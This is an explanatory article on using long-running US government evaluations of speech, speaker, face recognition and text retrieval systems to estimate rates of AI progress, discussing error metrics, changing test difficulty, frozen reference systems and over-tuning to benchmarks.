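# Long-running government evaluations as evidence for forecasting AI progress

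## What the evaluation programmes are and what they measure

Since the late 1980s, two United States government agencies have run public tests of robots, text search systems, and software that recognises speech, voices and faces. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the military. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurements and standards. In each test, many teams attempt the same task and the organisers score them all in the same way. An evaluation series is a set of such tests that one body repeats on a broadly constant task, and some series now span about three decades. They are useful to forecasters because few records of progress in artificial intelligence are as long, and the organisers have no product to sell. The results need careful interpretation because a score depends heavily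 on who ran the software, which data they used, and which kind of error the organisers chose to report.

### The programmes in order of age

The earliest evaluations tested speech transcription, which means turning recorded speech into text. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a copy of a NIST chart, begins in 1988 with read sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. DARPA sponsored the work and NIST ran the tests. The task kept its name while the recordings grew harder, with larger vocabularies, then telephone conversations, then broadcast news. From 2002 NIST continued with a series called Rich Transcription. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists the last round in 2009, which used recordings of meetings. A newer series, which NIST's *Open Speech Analytic Technologies Evaluations* describes, had a pilot in 2017 and a first full round in 2019. It covers speech in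 very difficult acoustic conditions and does not continue the old series.

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) has run every year since 1992. Its original main task, ad hoc retrieval, imitated a researcher in a library. The system received a new question, searched a fixed set of documents and returned a list with the most useful ones at the top. According to Sparck Jones (2000), in *Further reflections on TREC*, DARPA and NIST sponsored the conference jointly, NIST managed it, and nearly all teams took part without funding from either. The main ad hoc task ended in 1999, and TREC now consists entirely of "tracks", specialised tasks that are added and dropped over time. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, count 22 participating groups in 1992, a peak of 121 in 2011 and 73 in 2025. NIST's *Call for Participation* lists seven tracks for 2026, most of them about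 language models that search and write answers. A 2027 edition is planned, but TREC (2026) requires anyone proposing a track to have a plan for judging the results without NIST's resources.

Face recognition followed in 1993 with the Face Recognition Technology programme (FERET), which the Defense Department's counterdrug technology office sponsored through DARPA until 1997. Its successor, the Face Recognition Vendor Test, tested commercial suppliers' systems. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2000* (Blackburn, Phillips and Bone, 2001) names DARPA, the counterdrug programme and the National Institute of Justice as sponsors of the first round, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* lists later rounds in 2002, 2006, 2010, 2013 and 2018. The test covers verification, where the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, and identification, where it searches a database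 for a face. NIST has since renamed the recognition part the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and runs it continuously, with a limit of one submission per developer every four months, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported that the tests paused in August 2025. They have since resumed; IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, announced new results from the identification test in August 2026.

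Since 1996, NIST has run a separate series of evaluations for speaker recognition, the task of deciding whether a given person is talking in a recording. *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations* (Greenberg, 2024) reports that the first round had 10 systems and 4,000 trials, and that recent rounds have had hundreds of systems and millions of trials. About twenty rounds have taken place. The latest, in 2024, had 11 teams from 26 sites (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025, *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*).

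DARPA's challenges are the youngest of the programmes. They are also the least like a series, because each one ends with a final event and the next usually has a different task. In March 2004 DARPA offered a million dollars to the team whose driverless vehicle could cross a stretch of the Mojave Desert fastest. It repeated the desert race in 2005, moved to city streets in 2007, and later held challenges for disaster-response robots (final in 2015), underground search (2021) and software that finds and repairs security flaws (2025), among others. DARPA sponsors each challenge, sets its rules and pays the prizes.

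### Who holds the data and who runs the system

In the face tests, developers give NIST their software as a compiled library that fits an interface NIST specifies, and NIST runs it as a black box on its own computers. The photographs are a sequestered test set, meaning that developers never see them and so cannot tune their systems to them. FERET already divided its images in this way, and *The FERET database and evaluation procedure for face-recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues, 1998) describes one portion for developers and another for testing only. The tests later grew, and *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports results for 127 algorithms, tested mainly on 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people.

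This arrangement prevents the easiest ways of inflating a score, because nobody at the developer can study the hard cases, correct the output by hand or train on the answers. The photographs also stay at NIST, so NIST can reuse them, which is probably the design's most valuable property for a forecaster. In 2018, NIST rebuilt the dataset behind its 2014 report and repeated that test exactly.

NIST does not find out how the submitted software works or what its developers trained it on. Entry is voluntary, and Grother and colleagues note that most academic groups active in the field and a number of companies did not enter. The entries are prototypes, and NIST tests them on stored photographs rather than in live encounters, so it cannot measure what happens when a traveller looks away from the camera at a border gate.

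For speaker recognition, by contrast, NIST sends the recordings to participants, who process them on their own machines and return a score for each trial. Under its plan for the 2024 round (NIST, 2024), NIST withholds the answer keys and makes participants agree to treat every trial separately and not to listen to the recordings. Withholding the keys protects against training on the answers. Local processing lets a university laboratory enter a research system that would be hard to package for someone else's computer. But because NIST never runs the systems itself, it has to trust participants not to listen to the recordings.

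A second drawback is that NIST can no longer use a test set as a secret one after distributing it. The 2024 plan lists the 2016 and 2021 test sets among the data participants may train on. Each round therefore needs fresh recordings, and a change in scores may come from the recordings as much as from the systems. The plan also requires every team to enter a "fixed" condition, in which all teams train on the same speech data. Teams may add an "open" condition, in which they train on any data they like. The gap between a team's two results gives some idea of how much of its performance comes from extra data.

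TREC also collects outputs, but the answer key does not yet exist when the teams submit them. For a new test collection (a fixed set of documents, queries and human relevance judgements), participants get the documents and queries and return ranked lists of documents. NIST then merges the top documents from many of those lists into a pool. Its assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, judge only the documents in the pool, and all others count as irrelevant.

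Nobody can train on judgements that people have yet to make, so the protection is strong in the year of the test. The weakness appears later, when a new kind of system run on the old collection finds relevant documents that no assessor saw. The effect was small for the early collections. Soboroff and Awad report a check by the information scientist Justin Zobel, who rescored each run on the 1996 collection without the relevant documents that it alone had found. Counting those documents raised a run's score by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most. Pools cover a smaller share of the documents in much larger collections, and by 2005 TREC had produced a collection whose judgements were biased against some types of run. TREC also accepts "manual" runs, in which a person helps to write or rewrite the query, so anyone tracing the progress of software has to separate these from the automatic runs.

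In a DARPA challenge, each team brings its complete machine to a site and runs it in front of judges. This exposes problems that a recorded dataset leaves out, such as dust, broken sensors and early software crashes. It also makes selective reporting difficult. However, the format cannot provide repeated trials. Suppose one vehicle would finish a course nine times in ten and another five times in ten. If each gets a single run, there is a 45% chance that both finish, and the judges then cannot use failures to distinguish them. The organisers also choose the course, so the result reflects what they considered difficult at the time.

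### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A recognition system gives each comparison a similarity score, and someone picks a threshold above which the score counts as a match. A miss is a true match that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is a wrong match that scores above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

The following figures are invented. They describe one speaker recognition system on 1,000 recordings of the right person and 10,000 recordings of somebody else.

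| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) | 9.91 |
| Medium | 40 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 4.00 |
| High | 120 (12%) | 50 (0.5%) | 0.62 |
| Very high | 250 (25%) | 10 (0.1%) | 0.35 |

Each row gives the rates of misses and false alarms at one threshold setting, called an operating point. The equal error rate (EER) is the rate at which the two are equal, here 4%. Another report might instead give the miss rate at one false alarm per thousand, here 25%. Both figures correctly describe the same system on the same recordings, so a forecaster who compared the EER from one year with the miss rate from another would see a large change even if performance had stayed the same.

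The EER is popular because it reduces the whole trade-off to one number, but it can sit far from any setting that a sensible user would choose. The last column shows this with a cost that NIST used in 2024. Assume that the target speaker is present in one trial out of a hundred and that both errors are equally expensive. Wrong speakers then outnumber right ones by 99 to 1, and the cost is

cost = miss rate + 99 × false alarm rate.

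NIST scales the cost so that a system that ignores the recording and always answers "no" gets 1. The invented system gets 0.04 + 99 × 0.04 = 4.00 at the equal-error threshold, which is worse than always answering "no", and 0.35 at the strictest threshold. The official measure averages this cost with a second one, which assumes one target in 200 trials. NIST also fixes the thresholds in advance from these assumptions, so a system loses points if it ranks the trials well but puts its scores on the wrong scale.

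In database searches, the false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return the right person. If police run 1,000 searches for people on file and 985 return the right person, the FNIR is 1.5%. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people *not* on file that return somebody.

The miss rate depends heavily on the threshold. Grother and colleagues ran one of the best algorithms of 2018 on a database of 12 million people. With no threshold, it failed to put the right person at the top of the list in 0.45% of searches. With a threshold strict enough to allow only one false positive per thousand searches, it missed 15.8%, about 35 times as many. In most of the additional misses, the right face still came first but scored too low to clear the threshold. A detective with one photograph and enough time can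 do without a threshold and look through the candidates, but a passport office handles too many applications to do that. For an office that handles 10,000 applications a day and can review ten cases an hour, Grother and colleagues suggest a false positive rate of 0.024, which produces 240 alarms a day, or ten an hour around the clock. NIST therefore treats the threshold as a policy choice for the system's owner.

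If the software compares a face with each database entry separately, false positives grow roughly in proportion to the number of entries. A false positive rate of one in a billion per comparison becomes about one in a thousand per search when the database holds a million people. A false negative identification rate (FNIR) is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the database, the false positive rate and the number of candidates that a reviewer examines.

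NIST reports miss rates rather than hit rates, and forecasters might do the same, because miss rates make changes in the number of failures easier to see. When the hit rate falls from 98.5% to 97%, the miss rate doubles from 1.5% to 3%, so an access gate wrongly turns away twice as many people.

### Scoring transcripts and ranked lists

Transcription is scored by word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. For example, if the reference is "the ship leaves port at nine on Monday" and the software outputs "the ship leaves the port at five Monday", it has added "the", replaced "nine" with "five" and dropped "on". That makes three errors against eight reference words, a WER of 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. WER also gives the harmless extra "the" the same weight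 as the wrong departure time.

A WER also depends on how much computing the rules allow. In DARPA's 1998 test on broadcast news, the lowest rate was 13.5% in the main condition and 16.1% among systems that had to finish in less than ten times the length of the recording (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*). A low rate on one kind of speech also does not guarantee a low rate on another. *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova and Flynn, 2021) found that systems with impressive benchmark results still had difficulty generalising across uses.

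Retrieval scores are based on precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system returned. Mean average precision combines them into a score from 0 to 1 for how high a system ranks the relevant documents, averaged over queries. Suppose a query has four relevant documents, and the system puts three of them at ranks 1, 3 and 6 and misses the fourth. Precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. These add up to 2.17, and dividing by all four relevant documents gives an average precision of 0.54. If a second query scores 0.50, the mean average precision over the two is 0.52.

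Unlike a miss rate, such a number has no direct meaning for a user. It also depends on judgements of relevance, which differ between assessors and even for one assessor on different days. Soboroff and Awad defend the method on the narrower ground that comparisons between systems stay stable when the judgements change. This supports claims that one method beats another on a given collection, but gives much less support to reading 0.52 as an absolute level of ability. The standard scoring program prints about 85 numbers for each run, so a careless or motivated reader can usually find one that is rising.

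### What the organisers wanted to know

Most of these programmes exist to steer research. NIST's *Speaker Recognition* says the speaker series is meant to advance the technology and find the most promising algorithmic approaches. NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)* says the early face tests were meant to measure progress and identify research directions. By contrast, the agency's computing tests of earlier decades, such as checks on whether a compiler followed the standard for the COBOL programming language, served mainly to help federal agencies buy good products (Hogan, Carnahan and colleagues, 2001, *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST*).

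The face vendor tests fall somewhere between the two. NIST says they should help government and law enforcement agencies decide where and how to deploy the technology, and mentions research directions second. Officials have used them that way; according to NIST, key results from the 2002 round went into a report to Congress on border security. Of all the evaluations, these come closest to testing what a buyer could get, though even here many of the entries are prototypes.

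NIST has warned readers not to treat results from the speaker series as product tests. *SRE12 Results*, on the 2012 round, explains that commercial developers generally entered research systems that were not for sale, and that NIST scored the systems' output without examining the systems themselves. NIST had chosen the data, rules and measures to support research, and it tells readers not to infer from the results how well the systems would perform in applications, or which product is best for one. By 2024, the rules also barred participants from advertising their standing and from publicly comparing themselves with a named rival without that rival's written consent, and NIST's summary charts left out participants' names. An outsider therefore often cannot tell who built the best system in a given round, or whether it was ever sold.

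TREC is similarly removed from everyday use. Sparck Jones observed that nearly all of its work had been done without real users, and thought this was a legitimate trade-off for controlled experiments.

Forecasters want to know three things from these records that the organisers mostly did not set out to measure. The first is the rate of progress, meaning how fast an error rate falls and whether it keeps falling at the same pace. Measuring this requires a test that stays constant, but organisers who want to steer research have good reason to make a task harder once teams have mastered it. The second is how much further errors can fall before those that remain come from wrong labels and unusable recordings, which no better system could remove. The third is the delay between the leading entry and a system that an agency, company or the public relies on in ordinary operation. The evaluations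 do not measure this delay, but after the 2018 face tests Grother and colleagues at NIST advised prospective users to check whether the algorithms already installed were older than the prototypes in the report, and to ask their suppliers for the latest versions.

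## Making scores from different years comparable

The lowest error rate in each year of an evaluation series depends on both how good the best entry was and how hard that year's test was. Differences in difficulty can badly distort the apparent trend in progress, as in NIST's speaker recognition evaluations, where NIST changed the recordings, the rules or the scoring formula in almost every round.

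### What changed between rounds

In a speaker recognition trial, the system receives an enrolment recording of the target speaker's voice and a test recording in which that person may or may not be talking. The table lists the main changes to the test recordings. The details for the early rounds come from *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles* (Przybocki, Martin and Le, 2006), an update to an earlier paper. Those for 2004 to 2018 come mainly from *13 years of speaker recognition research at BUT* (Matějka, Plchot and colleagues, 2020), by a group at Brno University of Technology that has entered the evaluations since 2006. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 round, and NIST's evaluation plan covers 2024.

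| Rounds | Recordings | Languages | Speech in a test recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996–2001 | Switchboard collections, landline calls | English | Generally up to 30 seconds |
| 2002–2003 | Switchboard collections, mobile calls | English | Generally up to 30 seconds |
| 2004–2006 | Mixer collection, landline and mobile calls | Mostly English, some Arabic, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish | About 2.5 minutes |
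| 2010 | Mixer-6 and Greybeard collections | English | About 2.5 minutes |
| 2016 | Calls from outside the United States | Cantonese and Tagalog | 10 to 60 seconds |
| 2018 | Calls from outside the United States, plus sound from online videos | Tunisian Arabic (calls) | 10 to 60 seconds (calls) |
| 2021 | WeCanTalk collection, calls and videos | Cantonese, English and Mandarin | 10 to 60 seconds |
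| 2024 | TELVID collection, calls and videos, some with several speakers | Tunisian Arabic, French and English | 5 to 60 seconds |

The table leaves out some large changes. In 2012, NIST let systems use prior knowledge of some target speakers when they scored a trial. *The NIST 2014 speaker recognition i-vector machine learning challenge* describes a 2014 test in which participants received no audio, only a list of numbers that NIST had computed from each recording. Because everyone started from the same inputs, the test isolated the last stage of a recognition system, but its scores have no counterpart in other years. In 2021, about two thirds of the target trials in the main audio test paired recordings in two different languages, and over half paired a telephone call with the sound from a video.

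The scoring formula changed as well. Up to 2006, NIST treated a miss as ten times as costly as a false alarm and assumed that the target was talking in one trial out of a hundred. On the scale where always answering "no" costs 1, this gives

cost = miss rate + 9.9 × false alarm rate.

*The NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation* (Martin and Greenberg, 2010) describes a new measure that NIST adopted that year, which gave false alarms more weight. The 2021 measure averaged two error scores, weighting the false alarm rate by 99 in one and 19 in the other. In 2024 the weights were 99 and 199.

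If the owner of the invented system from the previous section picks whichever of its four thresholds gives the lowest cost under each formula, that cost is 0.17 under the rules used up to 2006, 0.28 under those of 2021 and 0.40 under those of 2024. The cost more than doubles, although the system and the recordings are the same. For this reason, Matějka and colleagues used the EER throughout their comparison of different years.

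Changes in difficulty are not random, so a long series will not average them out. *Two decades into speaker recognition evaluation are we there yet* says a hallmark of the series is that NIST moves to more challenging data as the technology improves. Because tests tend to get harder as systems get better, a chart of each year's best scores will usually understate progress. There are exceptions, such as 2010, when NIST went back to English only.

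The number of entrants also varies. Przybocki and colleagues counted 27 participants in 2005 and 39 registrations for 2006, while 15 teams entered in 2021 and 11 in 2024. The best of 39 entries will tend to beat the best of 11, even if the typical entry is equally good.

### How a change of test can hide progress

In two-speaker detection, one of NIST's early tests, the system had to decide whether the target was one of the two people talking on a telephone call, with both sides recorded on a single channel. Przybocki and colleagues report that the best results generally improved from 1999 to 2005, with a setback in 2002 and 2003, when NIST switched from landline to mobile calls. The invented figures below show how such a switch can hide progress.

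| Year | Type of call | Best EER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Landline | 10.0% |
| 2 | Landline | 9.0% |
| 3 | Landline | 8.1% |
| 4 | Mobile | 12.0% |
| 5 | Mobile | 10.8% |

Across the five years, the best EER rises from 10.0% to 10.8%, a relative increase of 8%. Within each type of call, however, it falls by 10% a year. The overall rise comes entirely from the jump of 48% between years 3 and 4, when the type of call changes.

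In NIST's real series, mobile phones may not explain the whole setback. Until 2001, the enrolment recordings contained only the target speaker. From 2002 they too contained both sides of a call, so the system first had to work out which voice was common to three conversations. NIST made both changes at once, so their effects cannot be separated using the published scores.

A forecaster can still use the steps that do not cross the break. In the invented series, the error fell by 10% in each of these three steps. If systems improved at the same pace between years 3 and 4, the error on a constant test would have fallen by about 34% over the four years. The old test would then have given an EER of 7.3% in year 4 instead of 12.0%, so the new test was about 65% harder by this measure. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed pace, because it supplies one of the four yearly steps.

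Yearly changes of this size may also be partly noise. If a test has 1,000 independent target trials and the true miss rate is 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, roughly as large as the yearly falls in the table. The uncertainty is larger if the same speakers appear in many trials. In 2021, Sadjadi and colleagues accounted for this by repeatedly resampling the speakers and recalculating each team's score. The best audio system was clearly ahead of the rest, but they could not distinguish the next three from one another.

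NIST's two-speaker results soon recovered. Przybocki and colleagues report that the best results came in 2004 and 2005, on a mixture of landline and mobile calls. A forecaster in 2003 who treated the setback as a trend would have predicted further decline, when results were about to improve.

### Why similar conditions are not enough

The simplest remedy is to compare only similar trials. NIST tried this with its main test, in which only one person speaks. To compare the 2004 round with the rounds from 1996 to 2001, it selected landline calls and scored the systems on 30-second test recordings as well as whole conversations. The best 2004 system did worse on the 30-second recordings than the best systems of several earlier years.

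Speaker recognition had probably not got worse. Przybocki and colleagues concluded, as participants generally did, that the new Mixer recordings were harder. They pointed to differences that the selection had not removed. In the older Switchboard data, a target speaker sometimes used the same telephone in the enrolment and test recordings, so recognising the telephone could help a system. In Mixer, the target always called from a different number. When a target had several enrolment recordings, those in Switchboard often came from several handsets, which helps a system learn what stays constant in a voice, while those in Mixer all came from one.

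Matching therefore only removes the differences that somebody has thought of and recorded. The remaining approaches measure difficulty by running systems.

### Reusing the same recordings

If two systems process the same data under the same rules, a difference in their scores cannot come from a change in the test. NIST can test face recognition systems this way fairly easily because it keeps the photographs. It has also tested speaker recognition systems this way, in an online challenge that used the same telephone recordings throughout. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes the challenge from its start in August 2020 to December 2021. In that time, 33 teams made more than 4,400 valid submissions, and several of the leading teams improved substantially.

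NIST also built a reference system using a design that was state of the art in 2019, and the best entries beat it by more than 50%. This is a cleaner measure of progress than any comparison between rounds, but it does not isolate the effect of better methods, because NIST trained its system on about 6,800 speakers, whereas some teams had private collections with more than 200,000.

Repeated use of the same recordings creates a different problem. Teams could submit three times a day and see their results on a public leaderboard, so they could keep whatever happened to work on those recordings. To limit this, NIST did not reveal where the recordings came from until December 2021. It also split the speakers into a "progress" set for the live leaderboard and a larger "test" set with less frequent updates, and did not tell participants which trials belonged to which set. Scores were slightly better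 on the test set, whereas heavy tuning to the live leaderboard would probably have made them better on the progress set. This is only mildly reassuring, because the two sets contained different speakers and partly different languages, and teams eventually saw results for both.

Older test sets can serve the same purpose once the answers are public. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *2012 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Test Set* (2026) and *2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Development and Test Set* (2025) both include the answer keys. Anyone can run a current system on them and compare its results with those of the original entries. The main risk is that the current system has already been trained on the answers.

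### Rerunning a frozen system

When the test has changed, an old system can act as a measuring instrument. A frozen system is one that its developers keep unchanged and run again on new test data. If its error rate rises, the new data are harder for it, and if the rate falls, they are easier. The change in the best score then splits into two factors:

new system on new test ÷ old system on old test = (old system on new test ÷ old system on old test) × (new system on new test ÷ old system on new test).

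The first factor on the right measures the change in the test, and the second measures the change in the systems. Suppose the old system had an EER of 10% on the old test and 9% on the new one, and a new system has an EER of 5% on the new test. The EER has halved overall. The easier test accounts for a factor of 0.90, and the better system for a factor of 0.56.

In NIST's 2005 speaker recognition evaluation, the best equal error rate (EER) in the main test was about half that of 2004, and seven systems did at least as well as the best of the year before. At a miss rate of 10%, the false alarm rate fell by a factor of about fifteen. Such a large gain in one year raised the suspicion that the 2005 test was easier, even though both years' recordings came from the same Mixer collection. A couple of participants therefore ran the systems they had kept from 2004 on the 2005 recordings. Przybocki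 and colleagues report that the results suggested the new data might be slightly easier, but that this explained only a small part of the gain.

NIST made one other rule change in 2005, supplying the other half of each conversation as well, which could help a system model what the two people were talking about. Most of the seven leading systems did not use it, so it is unlikely to explain the general improvement.

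The improvement between the same two systems was either twofold or fifteenfold, depending on the operating point. Some difference is normal. If the scores for right and wrong speakers follow two bell curves of equal width, moving the curves far enough apart to cut the EER from 10% to 5% also cuts the false alarm rate at a 10% miss rate from 10% to about 2.2%, a factor of four and a half. The actual factor in 2005 was much larger, so the new systems had probably improved most where false alarms are rare, the region NIST considered most interesting. A forecaster who quotes only the EER would miss most of this improvement, but the factor of fifteen alone would greatly overstate the gain for users who work near the equal-error threshold.

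Frozen systems are useful, and researchers have also used them at TREC, with the SMART search system, but they have limits. Somebody has to keep the old software working. The participants who did so in 2005 reran their own systems, which may not have included the best entry of 2004. More fundamentally, a test can be harder for one system than for another. If the new recordings contain a kind of noise that old systems handle badly and new ones handle well, the frozen system will make the test look harder than it is for current technology. It is therefore better to use several frozen systems of different designs than one.

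Evaluators can also freeze a method and retrain it on current data. NIST's reference system for the 2021 round used a 2019 design and newer training data. The best entries beat it by more than 44% on the same recordings. This comparison accounts for the larger supply of training data, but the entrants' margin still includes gains from private data and from combining several systems into one.

### Training every method on outside data

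Matějka and colleagues extended the idea to 14 years of tests. They rebuilt five methods, each once state of the art, and ran them on NIST's telephone tests from 2004, 2006, 2008, 2010, 2016 and 2018. They left out 2005 because it overlapped heavily with 2006, and 2012 because its rules were very different. From 2016 they used only the Cantonese recordings.

All five methods begin with measurements of short slices of sound. In order of age, they are:

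- **Gaussian mixture model:** fits a statistical model to the target's voice and compares it with a model of speakers in general. It makes almost no correction for the telephone.
- **Eigen-channel compensation:** adds a learned correction for differences between telephones and lines.
- **Joint factor analysis:** also learns from data how voices typically differ.
- **I-vectors:** compress each recording into 600 numbers. A separate model then compares two recordings while discounting the effects of the channel.
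- **X-vectors:** also represent a recording as a list of numbers, but a neural network produces them after training to tell thousands of speakers apart.

To measure the difficulty of the tests, the researchers trained all five methods on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube with 7,146 speakers. None of it came from NIST, so no test had the advantage of resembling the training data. Because the methods and training data stayed the same, only the test varied. The EER rose over the years for most of the methods, most clearly for joint factor analysis and i-vectors. The researchers conclude that the tests generally became harder. They attribute much of the change from 2016 onwards to shorter recordings. Enrolment recordings had shrunk from about 140 seconds of speech to 60, and test recordings from about 140 to 35. They also cite the switch away from English and the collection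 of calls outside the United States.

For x-vectors, the trend was flatter up to 2010, which suggests that the tests from 2004 to 2010 were about equally hard for this method. The difficulty of a test therefore depends partly on the system, so no single correction factor will convert one year's scores into another's for all systems. Very weak systems are also unreliable for measuring a test's difficulty. Matějka and colleagues disregarded the plain Gaussian model's results in this comparison, and found those for eigen-channel compensation difficult to interpret because its EER exceeded 20% on several tests.

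Training on outside data introduces its own bias. YouTube interviews do not sound like telephone calls, so every method had higher error rates than it would have had with suitable data. A test may also look hard only because its audio is unlike YouTube's. A trend in this experiment is more informative than any one result.

### Better methods or more training data

Each new round had brought better methods but also more recordings to train on, and sceptics had long suspected that a simple method from the 1990s would do as well as a neural network if it had the same data. The Brno group's main experiment addressed this by training each method using only recordings released before the year of the test. This provided 2,594 speakers and 1,139 hours of speech for 2004, and 7,140 speakers and 4,138 hours for 2018.

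Newer methods generally did better than older ones. In 2004, however, x-vectors did worse than i-vectors, joint factor analysis and eigen-channel compensation, probably because the neural network had too little training data and the data were all in English, while the test included five languages. By 2006 x-vectors led, and a single x-vector system, limited to data available at the time, beat the combination of 11 systems that the group and its partners had entered that year. X-vectors extended their lead in 2008 and 2010 but were about level with i-vectors in 2016. In 2018 each newer method improved on the one before.

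Another experiment used the same 2010 test and varied only the amount of training data. The Gaussian model gained almost nothing from more data. The three methods developed between the Gaussian model and x-vectors improved gradually up to about 5,200 speakers and then levelled off. X-vectors needed about 2,900 speakers to work properly, and they improved considerably as researchers added more.

These results count against the sceptics, because the old method could not benefit from a larger collection. They also count against treating method and data as separate contributions that can be added together. Much of the newer methods' advantage was that they could learn from data that would not have helped the older ones.

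The experiment shows only that the recordings were sufficient for the performance of 2018. It doesn't show that this performance was already within reach in 2006. The x-vector design took more than a decade of further research, and its developers knew much more about what works on these tests than anyone did in 2006. The researchers also had modern computers.

The group also found a clear case of over-tuning. The 2010 test became a favourite benchmark because it was the last ordinary round entirely in English. Over time, the best published EERs on its telephone condition fell below 1%. Matějka and colleagues attribute this partly to researchers who adjusted their model settings and choice of training data to suit that test. When the group ran its own systems without special tuning, it got results similar to those from the 2010 evaluation. Scores from the original round are therefore safer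 for forecasting than the best scores later published on the same recordings. In a series that mixes the two, some of the apparent progress comes from tuning to the test.

The paper ends with two tests from outside NIST's series, one of speech from uncontrolled settings and one of speech replayed in noisy rooms. On these tests, the researchers changed one thing at a time. They first replaced the oldest method with the newest, using NIST's telephone data for training, then switched the training data to VoxCeleb, and then used full-quality sound instead of telephone-quality sound. Each step reduced the error. An x-vector system restricted to telephone-quality sound still beat an i-vector system with full-quality sound, which is good evidence that the method itself mattered.

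### What the 2024 round adds

The 2024 evaluation introduced another new collection, shorter recordings, segments with several speakers and new cost weights. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for individual systems from a team that includes the Brno group. The lowest EER was 10.2% with only the training data NIST allowed in the fixed condition, and 6.5% with any data allowed. Comparing these raw scores with the sub-1% results on the 2010 test would suggest that errors had become at least six times as frequent.

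The same paper gives a good reason not to believe this. One publicly available network had an EER of 0.76% on a standard VoxCeleb test. After further training on telephone speech, its EER on the 2024 evaluation was 8.06%, more than ten times as high. The ranking of designs also changed. A recent network called ReDimNet had set records on VoxCeleb, but the version that the team entered had an EER of 14.3% in 2024, much worse than the 10.2% of an older type of network.

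The round also showed how training data and method affected error rates. A network of one standard size had an EER of 10.4% when trained on the data NIST permitted, which was mainly a telephone collection with 6,867 speakers. A similar network first trained on 111,284 speakers from YouTube had an EER of 7.6%, about a quarter lower, though the comparison is imperfect because the two networks summarised the recordings in slightly different ways. More data did not always help. A model first trained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages had an EER of 11.7%. Lengthening the training excerpts from 6 to 40 seconds in the final stage cut the YouTube-trained network's EER from 8.5% to 6.5%.

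Greenberg and colleagues also found significant gains from unrestricted training data across the evaluation. In their results, some systems did better with three enrolment recordings of 10 seconds than with three of 60 seconds, and the differences were smaller than expected. It is therefore risky to correct old scores by intuition, for instance by assuming that shorter enrolment recordings always make a test much harder. Shortening the test recording did have a marked effect on a leading system in the telephone challenge, which performed worse when the length fell from 20 seconds to 10. The 2024 test used test recordings as short as 5 seconds.

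The organisers of a special session at Odyssey 2026, a speaker recognition workshop, noted that many publications on the 2024 round had been summaries and called for deeper analysis. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of the amount of enrolment speech, the number of enrolment recordings, the audio source, the language, the presence of several speakers and the combination of systems. These comparisons within one round help explain why some trials are harder than others, but do not put the 2024 scores on the same scale as those from 2021 or earlier.

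Running the same frozen system on both tests could link the scores from the two years. Using a 2024 system would be risky, because NIST allowed teams to train on the 2021 test set. Using a 2021 system would be safer. NIST published a description of its 2021 reference system, so a researcher could rebuild it with the original training data and run it on the 2024 recordings, using the same cost weights for both years. In 2021, the best entries' cost was about 56% of the reference system's. If the best 2024 entry's cost were only 40%, the leading systems would have improved by about 29% between the two rounds, measured against that one reference system.

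## Calculating a rate of progress

Two error rates from comparable tests are enough to calculate a rate of progress. NIST's face recognition tests suit this well because NIST keeps the photographs and has several times run newer software on old ones. But the results from 1993 to 2018 form several short series, with a break wherever NIST changed the photographs, the task or the threshold.

### The leading results from 1993 to 2018

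The table gives the miss rate of a leading system in each round. In the searches, a miss means the system did not rank the right person first. Most of the figures up to 2010 come from *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011). The two figures at one false match in 100 come from NIST's announcement of the 2002 results, and the last two rows come from the 2018 report by Grother and colleagues.

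| Round | Task and photographs | Operating point | Miss rate | Comparable with the row above? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | Verification, FERET portraits | 1 false match in 1,000 | 79% | |
| 1997 | Verification, FERET portraits | 1 in 1,000 | 54% | Yes |
| 2000 | Verification, first vendor test | 1 in 100 | 20% | No, new test and threshold |
| 2002 | Verification, visa photographs | 1 in 100 | 10% | Roughly, according to NIST |
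| 2002 | Verification, visa photographs | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | No, stricter threshold |
| 2006 | Verification, visa photographs | 1 in 1,000 | 2.6% | Yes |
| 2010 | Verification, visa photographs | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | Yes |
| 2010 | Search of 1.6 million people, police mugshots | Top candidate, no threshold | 8% | No, new task |
| 2013 | Search of 1.6 million people, police mugshots | Top candidate, no threshold | 4.1% | Doubtful |
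| 2018 | Exact repeat of the 2013 test | Top candidate, no threshold | 0.23% | Yes |

The 1993 figure comes from a later reconstruction of eigenfaces, an early method that needed someone to supply the eye positions. The 1997 system found the face by itself, so the fall from 79% to 54% probably understates the progress.

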